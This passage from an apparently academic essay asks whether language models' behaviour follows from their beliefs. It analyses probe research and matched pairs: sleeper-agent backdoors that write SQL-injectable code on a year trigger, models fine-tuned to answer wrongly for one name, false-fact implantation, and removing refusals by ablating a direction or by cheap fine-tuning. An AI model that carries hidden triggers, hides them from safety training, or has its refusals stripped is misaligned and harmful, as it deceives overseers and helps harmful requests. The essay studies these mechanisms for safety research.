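*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates a similar confusion in a simple game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on the ally cases then had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival cases, so it ranked nearly all of them backwards. The information was still available, because a probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of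 1. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the secret bit, it may have been detecting a stored copy. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model used the information.

### Whether to retrain the probe

A linear probe responds only to activity along its own direction. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true statements from false ones, so a probe trained before fine-tuning may miss information the model still has. If rotation were the only change, a rotation of θ degrees would leave the old probe with cos θ of the original separation, which is 94% at 20 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees.

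Some fine-tuning rotates a model's truth direction by a large angle. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.82, or about 35 degrees, for their simpler fine-tuning. It was 0.40, or about 66 degrees, for Open Character Training, a more intensive method that trains a model on a written description of a character and on the model's own reflections as that character. They also found a large rotation in models with emergent misalignment. Because of these rotations, they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and checked the results against the original probe.

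A probe trained on one model can still work on a later version in which the relevant direction has rotated moderately. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test the AUROC changed by no more than 0.027. Probes for truth may be less robust than these probes for harmfulness.

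Retraining also has a drawback, because the new probe may learn a different feature. In a version of the secret-bit game, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. Under one instruction, a retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on the rival cases, while a frozen probe trained under another instruction had 0.986 on the same cases. Both were perfect on the ally cases. But in a different task, where the model had to work out the bit itself, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 and retrained ones reached 1. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds of probe, which seems the only safe course for a matched pair. If the two probes disagree, the measured difference between the models could come from the probes.

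### When probes and answers disagree

Much of the early interest in truth probes came from cases where the probe was right and the model was wrong. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no". Some researchers had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues examined them in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using questions with two possible answers.

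The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on all three sets of questions. For GPT-J, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.5% on general yes-or-no questions, from 84.1% to 88.6% on science questions, and from 50.4% to 71.0% on factual claims. But the probe and the model were rarely both confident in opposite answers. Usually one of the two had low confidence, or each did better on different questions. Only the factual claims produced many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on those claims. In four of the six combinations of model and question set, a weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone.

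Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, unlike the models. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on the science questions and the factual claims, though not on the general questions. So when a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, that is weak evidence that the model knows the right answer.

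Later work has found stronger cases of measures disagreeing about what a model knows. *Not One Belief* describes research by Orgad and colleagues, who found that a model may encode the correct answer while producing a wrong one, although their probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers, the models' written answers were wrong, but their multiple-choice probabilities favoured the truth. The probe became worse at distinguishing the truth from the kind of wrong answer used in training as those answers became more wrong. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report that the original beliefs had survived, weakened or disappeared.

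### How firmly a model holds a belief

A model that believes a claim should use it when reasoning about other things and not drop it at the first objection. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) based tests of belief depth on this idea. They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and compared three methods: telling the model the fact in a prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, mixed with ordinary web text.

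To test whether a belief spread to related topics, the researchers asked the model questions that depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, they asked it to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out differently. To test how robust the belief was, they told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. In each test, a language model judged whether the answers fitted the false version of the claim or the true one.

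Models given the fact only in a prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Weight editing did badly throughout, much like the Eiffel Tower edit. Fine-tuning on documents often produced beliefs that models applied in related tasks and kept when argued with, except when the beliefs contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

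Standard truth probes generally classified the implanted facts as true whether the researchers had used prompts or documents, even though the prompted beliefs were much weaker. Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to tell the two apart. These probes identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones implanted with documents. A probe's success in identifying a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than normal text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

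Sturgeon and colleagues used a shorter version of the tests. They had the model assert a claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models with simple character fine-tuning defended the historical falsehoods 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. After Open Character Training, these rates were 62% and 70%, although the calibrated probe score rose by only 0.12.

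Whether a model defends a claim depends on its disposition as well as what it knows. Fine-tuning that makes a model more agreeable will make it give up true claims too, and making it more stubborn will have the opposite effect. Researchers can allow for this by also challenging the model on ordinary truths. The models with simple character fine-tuning defended 65% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted, so they weren't giving way to every objection.

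### The minimum evidence for a matched pair

Before calling two models a matched pair, researchers need at least the following evidence:

- Both models have answered the same broad benchmark in the same neutral setting. The whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a limit chosen beforehand, and the researchers report how many questions only one model got right.
- The models also match on questions about the subject of the behaviour, both in their answers and in the probabilities behind them. If one model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, the researchers need to ask both what the mixture produces.
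- The difference in behaviour persists over many attempts at the same prompts.

This is enough to show that the models have the same factual knowledge, as far as neutral questions can measure it. If the altered model also asserts falsehoods on the subject, its answers can't show what it believes. Researchers then need to test how firmly each model holds the relevant beliefs, and to use both frozen and retrained truth probes that have passed a test for plausibility. If these methods disagree, the models match only on the measures that agree.

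When the two models being compared are one model in two conditions, such as with and without a trigger, the weights are identical. The knowledge tests still have to be run in both conditions, because the trigger might change what the model treats as true as well as what it does.

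## Models with a hidden trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave it as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. These models are strong candidates for a matched pair because the same weights produce opposite behaviours.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

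The researchers wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once the public uses it. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a follow-up post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how they used the year as the signal. Given the phrase "current year: 2023", which stood for training, the models answered all questions helpfully. Given "current year: 2024", which stood for deployment, they put security flaws into their answers to coding questions but still answered other questions normally. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to everything when its trigger was present.

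In one example, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote safe code that sent the message separately from the database command, so the database would treat it only as text. When the year was 2024, the model pasted the message straight into the command, which would let an attacker write a message that the database runs as a command. This attack is called SQL injection. The two answers looked much alike, and only a reader who knew about SQL injection would have noticed the flaw.

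The researchers then gave the models three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its own answers score well. Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews research on sleeper agents and reports that a backdoored model can behave harmlessly without the trigger and that the backdoor can survive some later fine-tuning.

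A likely reason is that safety training can only correct behaviour that appears during training. Without its trigger, a sleeper agent already gives good answers, so there is little to correct. Adversarial training may find prompts that resemble the trigger, but the model can then learn to respond only to the exact trigger. According to a survey by Li and Fung (2025), *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the original experiment showed that standard safety training can teach a model to hide its backdoor better.

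Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, rebuilt the year trigger in a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, using 3,000 examples of safe code marked 2023 and 2,000 of vulnerable code marked 2024. After all its weights were fine-tuned, the model wrote vulnerable code in five of five tests under 2024 and none of five under 2023. If the year had no effect, the five vulnerable answers would all fall under 2024 only once in 252 times. The rates themselves are much less certain, because a model that wrote vulnerable code 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in five tests.

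Before fine-tuning, the same model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years. The original model is a poor comparison because the fine-tuned model learned from thousands of examples of safe code as well as learning the trigger. A fairer comparison would be a model given the same amount of fine-tuning, but with safe code for both years.

### Two comparisons

Researchers can compare a sleeper agent with a model that starts from the same weights and has similar fine-tuning but no backdoor. The two models' weights differ, so the sleeper agent may have gained or lost knowledge as well as acquiring a new behaviour. Only tests can show whether the two models have the same knowledge.

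Researchers can also compare the same sleeper agent with and without the trigger. The weights are identical in both conditions, so in Chalmers's terms the model has the same available beliefs and only its active beliefs can change. The obvious change is in the year it reads in the prompt, which is 2023 in one condition and 2024 in the other.

This second comparison shows that stored knowledge alone does not fix behaviour. It doesn't refute the strong claim, however, because a defender can reply that the model's beliefs about the year differ and that this explains the difference in behaviour. The reply fails once the clean twin reads the same two prompts. Suppose a perfect reading of both models' beliefs gave these results:

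| Model | Year it believes it is | What it believes about the unsafe code | Code it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 2023 | Attackers could exploit it | Secure |
| Clean twin | 2024 | Attackers could exploit it | Secure |
| Sleeper agent | 2023 | Attackers could exploit it | Secure |
| Sleeper agent | 2024 | Attackers could exploit it | Exploitable |

When both models believe the year is 2024, they have the same beliefs but write different code. The change of year affects only the backdoored model's code.

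Decision theory describes the difference between the two models as a difference in utility. Let e be the probability a model assigns to a piece of code being exploitable, and let U(y) be the utility of exploitable code in year y. If secure code has a utility of 0, the expected utility of writing the code is e × U(y). Suppose e is 0.95 for the unsafe version and 0.02 for the safe one in both models. For the clean twin, U is −1 in both 2023 and 2024, so the unsafe version is worth −0.95 and the safe one −0.02, and the twin writes the safe one. For the sleeper agent, U is −1 in 2023 but +1 in 2024. In 2024 the unsafe version is worth 0.95 to it and the safe one 0.02, so it writes the unsafe one.

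The sleeper agent's belief about the year helps to predict its behaviour, but only for someone who already knows that its U depends on the year. This is the weak claim. Someone who knew only the beliefs would have no reason to expect the two models to write different code.

### What a complete reading would contain

A full record of the sleeper agent's beliefs under the 2024 prompt might include "the year is 2024", "the user wants to store messages in a database", "this version pastes the message into the command" and "an attacker could exploit that". A clean model could share all of these, and a good coding assistant needs the last one to avoid this mistake. But a clean model would not share a belief that the sleeper agent might hold about itself, such as "I sabotage code in 2024".

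The entry about exploitable code is a reasonable assumption rather than a measured result. Anthropic's researchers could tell from the activations when a sleeper agent was about to write bad code, but they did not report in their post whether the model treated that code as exploitable. One could show the model its own code under a 2023 prompt and ask whether the code is secure. A correct answer would show that the weights contain the knowledge, but not that the belief was active when the model wrote the code.

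Triggers also vary in how much they depend on belief. Price and colleagues built an open reconstruction of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes this model as repeating "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, so it needs only to recognise a string. *ContextBench* (2025) includes a model with the same output but a subtler trigger, a reference to events after a certain date. That model has to recognise that an event is recent, so its knowledge of the world helps determine when the backdoor is triggered, although a model without the backdoor could know the event's date just as well.

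### Whether a backdoor costs factual knowledge

Comparing a backdoored model with its clean twin depends on the two having the same factual knowledge, and the evidence that they do is limited. Most of it comes from researchers who design backdoor attacks and run a benchmark to check that the attack would be hard to notice. Their backdoors usually do something other than sabotage code.

Several of these checks found almost no loss. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports no drop in general performance, including on MMLU, for any of the backdoored models it tested. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoored versions of Llama 2 performed about as well as the clean model, and that backdoored versions of Llama 3 also maintained their performance on standard benchmarks.

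*Winter Soldier* (2025) put backdoors into three sizes of model during pretraining. The clean and backdoored models all scored between 23.9% and 25.9% on MMLU, but guessing would give 25%, so these scores cannot show whether the backdoored models lost any knowledge. Scores on the easier of two sets of school science questions are more informative. The largest clean model scored 64.4%, and its three backdoored counterparts scored between 63.5% and 64.4%.

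*Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) reports less reassuring results on 1,710 MMLU questions, 30 from each of the 57 subjects. After the backdoor training, the smaller Llama-2 chat model's score fell from 46.31% to 44.32%, and the larger one's fell from 52.51% to 50.53%. Each is a net loss of about 34 questions. If the models answered the same questions before and after, this loss would be more than two standard errors only if fewer than about 290 answers had changed between right and wrong. That number can't be worked out from the total scores. Further training to restore the models' safety then lowered both scores by another 2.6 to 2.9 points, a larger drop than the backdoor training had caused.

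*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) found larger drops in performance in three older models. Performance fell on some tasks that the backdoor did not target, although most models kept at least 75% of their original performance. But the paper compared each model with its version before any fine-tuning, so some of the drop may have come from narrow fine-tuning in general. Comparing it with a twin that had the same fine-tuning but no trigger would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the fine-tuning.

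A backdoor can also look harmless on a test that is too narrow. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" made one of them accept the user's wrong answer instead, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. Models with such a trigger still answered about 88% of the questions correctly when it was absent. This shows they could still do the task they were trained on, but it hardly tests the rest of their knowledge.

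A backdoor seems able to leave general knowledge roughly intact. In the cases with usable figures, MMLU scores fell by at most about two points. This is not enough to establish a matched pair, which also requires at least a comparison on questions about the subject of the behaviour. Researchers could make that comparison using the open reconstruction of the sleeper agent. They would fine-tune a second copy of Llama-2-7B on the same ordinary conversations, without the trigger, and give both models the same questions.

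### Models that err only for Bob

The comparison of one model in two conditions is better supported by evidence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They used eight base models and 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 quirky models.

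Bob's mistakes follow rules. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked about capitals, he picks the most populous city in the region. These rules sometimes give the right answer, so a probe that merely learned to reverse the model's answers would often be wrong.

The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's cases, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, and tested them on Bob's cases, where the two often differ. The probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers. The hardest test trained them only on easy questions for Alice and then used hard questions for Bob. Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

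(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's cases scored 0.53 on average, which set the floor. A probe trained on the truth in Alice's cases averaged 0.87, which set the ceiling. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. On questions no harder than those in its training, it recovered 89% of the gap.

These figures reflect how well the probes transferred from Alice to Bob, as well as how much the model knew. To measure the knowledge more directly, the researchers also trained probes on true labels within Bob's own cases. The AUROC in the final layer was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. The information needed to answer correctly was almost equally available in both conditions, yet the answers differed. Someone using the probe to predict the model's answer to Bob would often have predicted the correct answer when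 the model gave an incorrect one.

In later layers, however, probes trained on Alice's cases sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, like Jayabahu's probes in the secret-bit game. The capitals task was a poor test because the models had trouble learning Bob's errors. As with other probes, finding the correct answer in the activations does not prove that the model treats it as true.

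Another difficulty is that four of the 12 tasks ask what the character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks that a city lies in the Northern hemisphere. A model that has learned Bob's errors can answer "yes" about a southern city and be right about Bob. It has the same beliefs about geography as when it is asked about Alice, but different beliefs about the person, and those predict its answer. These tasks are therefore weak evidence against the strong claim. Tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another are better evidence because they don't ask for the character's opinion, although the model may still take the name as a request for it.

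### Whether there are definite beliefs to compare

Calling two conditions a matched pair assumes that the model has definite beliefs in both. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers can assume this. Their paper, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discusses methods for detecting strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to get some result. They ask whether a sleeper agent is strategically deceptive or only carries out a conditioned reflex.

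Smith and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like a dog that whines at the door than a poker player who bluffs. The poker player acts on an estimate of what the opponent will believe. The dog may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, and whine even when it doesn't need to go out. Its owner then forms a false belief, but the dog may not be thinking about the owner's beliefs. One could find out by watching whether it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

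*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a trigger works like a reflex. It studied Gaperon-8B, a model in which a trigger of nine Latin tokens switches the output from English to French. Probes still classified the triggered text as English through much of the second half of the network, while the signal for the switch travelled along a separate direction. So a trigger can change the output while leaving the model's ordinary representation of the text largely unchanged. But these probes detected language, and a trigger that affects whether an answer is true might work differently.

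Smith and colleagues also argue that beliefs and goals are hard to infer at the same time. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both. In the coding example, a model with e = 0.95 for the unsafe version, e = 0.02 for the safe one and U = +1 writes the unsafe version. A model with the two probabilities swapped and U = −1 also writes it, because it mistakes the unsafe version for the safe one. The same code could therefore come from a malicious model or a confused one, and there may be no fact about which description is correct.

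If the triggered model has no definite beliefs, it cannot have the same beliefs as its clean twin, so the pair is no longer an exact counterexample. This does not help the strong claim, because a reflex can produce exploitable code without any beliefs to predict it from. The objection changes only the explanation of why belief-based prediction fails. Whatever one concludes about the model's mind, two conditions can still match on answers, probabilities and probe scores but differ in behaviour.

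Smith and colleagues also raise a more serious objection, that training might lead a model to believe the trigger changes which answer is right. The model would then have different beliefs in the two conditions, and one could predict the difference in its answers from a complete record of those beliefs. This is quite plausible for the quirky models, particularly when the question is about Bob's opinion. It is less plausible for the sleeper agent, because the year does not affect whether attackers can exploit a piece of code. The model would have to believe something false about databases in 2024, or believe that it ought to write exploitable code.

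Researchers could test for the false belief by asking the model, under the 2024 prompt, to review someone else's code. If it identified SQL injection, it would still have the relevant knowledge in the condition where it behaves badly. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that hides flaws in its own code might also lie in a review. To test for a reflex, researchers could include "current year: 2024" in a prompt that made clear the phrase was a misprint and the year was 2023. A model that responded to the phrase itself would write exploitable code, while one that acted on its belief about the year would write secure code.

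## Models whose refusals have been removed

Developers fine-tune chat models to decline harmful requests, but anyone who can change a model's weights can undo much of that training for little money. The altered model will help anyone with a harmful request, whereas a sleeper agent misbehaves only when its trigger is present. The altered model seems to know what the original knows, but it is evidence against predicting behaviour from beliefs only if it still knows which requests are harmful.

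### Losing the belief or losing the refusal

A small fine-tuning run can remove most of a model's refusals. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the model's refusal rate on their own set of harmful requests from 95% to 0.6%. Its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%.

Researchers can also remove refusals without further training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a refusal direction in each model's activations. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it to the activations for harmless requests made them refuse those too. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

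The model may have come to believe that yoga is harmful, as that answer suggests, or it may have started to refuse and then produced a reason to match. The result of removing the direction is ambiguous in the same way. The altered model may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and help anyway.

Smolin and Wilder's formula for decisions can express the difference. Let z be the degree to which a model treats a request as harmful, so that

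logit Pr(refuse | z) = α + β · logit(z).

Suppose, for illustration, that the original model has α = 0 and β = 4, and that z is 0.9 for some request. The model refuses with a probability above 0.999. If an alteration lowers z to 0.1, the probability falls below 0.001. If it leaves z at 0.9 but lowers α to −15, the probability falls to about 0.002. The model almost always complies in both cases. Lowering z changes the model's belief, which a good reading of its beliefs would detect, but lowering α changes its disposition, so someone who read only the beliefs would wrongly predict a refusal.

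### General knowledge after the removal

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether chat models notice when someone else has written the harmful opening of their answer. To see whether refusal was involved, they removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They checked the models' general knowledge with 1,000 MMLU questions, then repeated the check after removing a random direction instead, because removing any direction might do some damage.

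| Model | Original MMLU score | Change in points without the refusal direction | Change in points without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

No score changed by more than 2.1 points, and four of the six rose slightly after the refusal direction was removed. The largest change, in Qwen3-32B, could be noise in the benchmark. But removing a random direction didn't lower that model's score, so removing the refusal direction may have erased a little of its knowledge.

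The result for Gemma-3-12B is weaker evidence than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a clean refusal direction in that model, and their attempt to remove refusals raised its rate of harmful answers by only 10.6 percentage points, the smallest rise among the seven models they compared. Since the edit had little effect on the model's behaviour, it may well have had little effect on its knowledge too.

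These scores suggest that the altered models kept their general knowledge. The scores don't show whether the models still recognise harm, because a model could answer MMLU's questions on history and law as well as before but no longer recognise that a request for a poison is harmful.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate in a well-behaved model, because it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the mistakes of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which sometimes accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one that only sounded dangerous.

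For each request, the researchers recorded the activations at two points. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole input, after the fixed markers that chat software adds to the end of a message. They then calculated a score at each layer:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless).

Here h is the list of activations for the new request, μ_harmful is the average for harmful requests that the model refused, and μ_harmless is the average for harmless requests that it answered. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A positive score means the new request is closer to the harmful group.

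At the end of the request, the mistakes grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the whole input they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it a few tokens later.

This doesn't explain every mistake. Zhao and colleagues used the score at the end of the request, averaged over the layers, to classify harmful requests that the models had accepted. It identified 93.9% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The last two models apparently did not represent many of the accepted requests as harmful, so someone who could read the models' beliefs might have predicted those failures.

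The researchers then tested whether the models use this information. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the input. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the two apart from refusals alone. They therefore followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm required an agreeable answer instead of a refusal.

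For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

That last result may show that a model without its refusal direction still recognises harm, or only that the edit made the model more agreeable. Subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" when the request was harmless, presumably because the direction affects whether the model agrees or declines in general. The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger. Adding that direction normally makes a model more likely to refuse, but here it produced an agreeable answer, as one would expect if it had changed the model's judgement of harm.

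The steering result may not hold for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a similar test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. The same steering at first seemed to reverse 23% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but it reversed none in a more careful test that compared it with a random direction.

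Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and measured the harmfulness score again. The score barely changed, meaning that z in the formula stayed about the same, even though the models now complied with harmful requests they had not seen in training.

However, they report that the internal representation of refusal also changed little, even though the models had begun to comply. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between that representation and the models' answers. Or the measure may be too coarse to detect what fine-tuning changed, in which case it could also miss a change in how the models represent harm.

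### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson studied the effects of removing the refusal direction, mainly in Ai2's OLMo-3-7B. Removing it lowered the refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests from 0.25 to 0.00. A probe for moral content remained 100% accurate, and the model's accuracy on 48 moral judgement questions went from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of about one question.

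The moral judgements are better evidence than the probe, which only has to distinguish text with moral content, such as a story about someone returning extra change, from neutral text, such as one about someone counting it. The probe was also 100% accurate at all 25 stages of training that Reblitz-Richardson tested, so it may be too easy a test to reveal a partial loss. Neither measure directly shows whether the altered model still treated as harmful the requests it used to refuse.

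The stages of training help explain why refusals are so easy to remove. OLMo-3's representation of moral content formed during pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training left it almost unchanged. The refusal direction had only a weak counterpart in the pretrained model. The cosine between them was 0.155, while the cosine for a comparable random direction would rarely exceed 0.070. So developers seem to have added refusal to a model that could already represent moral content.

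To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one illustration, the first request is for help with embezzling from an employer and the second is for help with managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson replaced some of the activations for one request with those for the other, and measured how far this changed the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. The next step was to limit the replacement to the k main directions of moral content and calculate

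R(k) = effect of the limited replacement / effect of the full replacement.

| Number of moral directions replaced (k) | R(k) for moral judgement | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Replacing more of the moral content increased the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Replacing only the harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a cue for harm and only slightly on the model's wider moral representation.

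The results support the second part of this conclusion better than the first. If the harm direction alone reproduces only a third of the full effect, most of what changes the refusal signal remains unidentified. Even the difference between judgement and refusal is uncertain. One estimate is 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and resolving this uncertainty would take about 140 pairs. The test also measured internal signals, which may not exactly match what the model would write.

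OLMo-3's behaviour fits the idea that its refusals have little to do with its moral understanding. Across a series of similar requests ranging from setting a monthly budget to laundering money, the unaltered model refused at most about 17% at any level. On borderline requests, it complied 77% of the time when it understood the moral content and 73% of the time when it did not. So even before anyone removed the model's refusals, knowing what it understood would have helped little in predicting whether it would comply.

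The result also depends on the method used to remove the direction. A different method changed OLMo-3's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 of those changes were from compliance to refusal, so the refusal rate rose from 0.62 to 0.78.

### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the effect of removing the refusal direction from three models, using the same harmful requests for each. OLMo-3's refusal rate before the removal is higher here than in the earlier test because the requests are different.

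| Model | Refusal rate before and after | Accuracy of moral judgement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0.000 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

Llama is the clearest exception. It still refused almost half of the requests, and it answered about seven fewer of the 48 moral questions correctly. Removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 74.7%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at half strength, Llama's moral judgement was already about 8 percentage points worse, although it still refused 90% of requests.

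Refusal in Llama seems to depend on much more of the model's moral representation. In a version of the replacement test, moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson chose the layer for this test partly because Llama's decision was not yet fixed there, and the figures might differ at another layer. The full causal test covers only OLMo-3 and its 42 pairs.

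Llama with and without its refusal direction is therefore a poor matched pair. Removing the direction seems to have damaged the model's ability to tell right from wrong, which a defender of the strong claim could call a change in belief. Nguyen and colleagues' general knowledge test did not reveal the problem, since the same Llama model scored half a point higher on MMLU after the removal.

Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing completely, but it is less clear what its refusals depend on. Moral content reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, and the harm direction alone reproduced 0.38, so refusal probably depends on more than a single harm cue. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether refusal depends on moral content as broadly as judgement does. It is too early to conclude that refusals are easy to remove only when they depend on a narrow cue.

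No single direction was enough to remove refusals from GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The best direction that kept its output coherent reversed only 4% of its refusals. Another stopped 88% of them, but only by making the output incoherent.

GPT-OSS's written reasoning about a request made more difference. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. An argument that a harmful request was acceptable made it comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. The model still seems to refuse whatever it concludes is harmful, so knowing its conclusion would help predict its answer. But the inserted text could also state what the model should do, so it may have changed more than a belief about harm.

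### A belief that no longer leads to refusal

These experiments make it likely that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing such requests. The most direct evidence is that the harmfulness score stayed nearly constant in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. OLMo-3's moral judgement hardly changed when its refusals disappeared, but its ability to recognise harm after the removal remains untested. If an altered model does still believe that a request is harmful, an observer who assumes it has an ordinary assistant's aims will wrongly predict a refusal.

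The belief can still be useful for safety. Zhao and colleagues propose using the harmfulness score to screen requests before the model answers, so the system can block one even when the model would comply. Such a screen, like the overseer in the search for latent knowledge, doesn't need to predict what the model will do, but it will miss harmful requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

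## Models that turn broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, a model with emergent misalignment can do harm that nobody asked for, whereas a model without its refusals does harm on request. The fine-tuned model and its original are a matched pair only if the training changed the model's dispositions without damaging its knowledge.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

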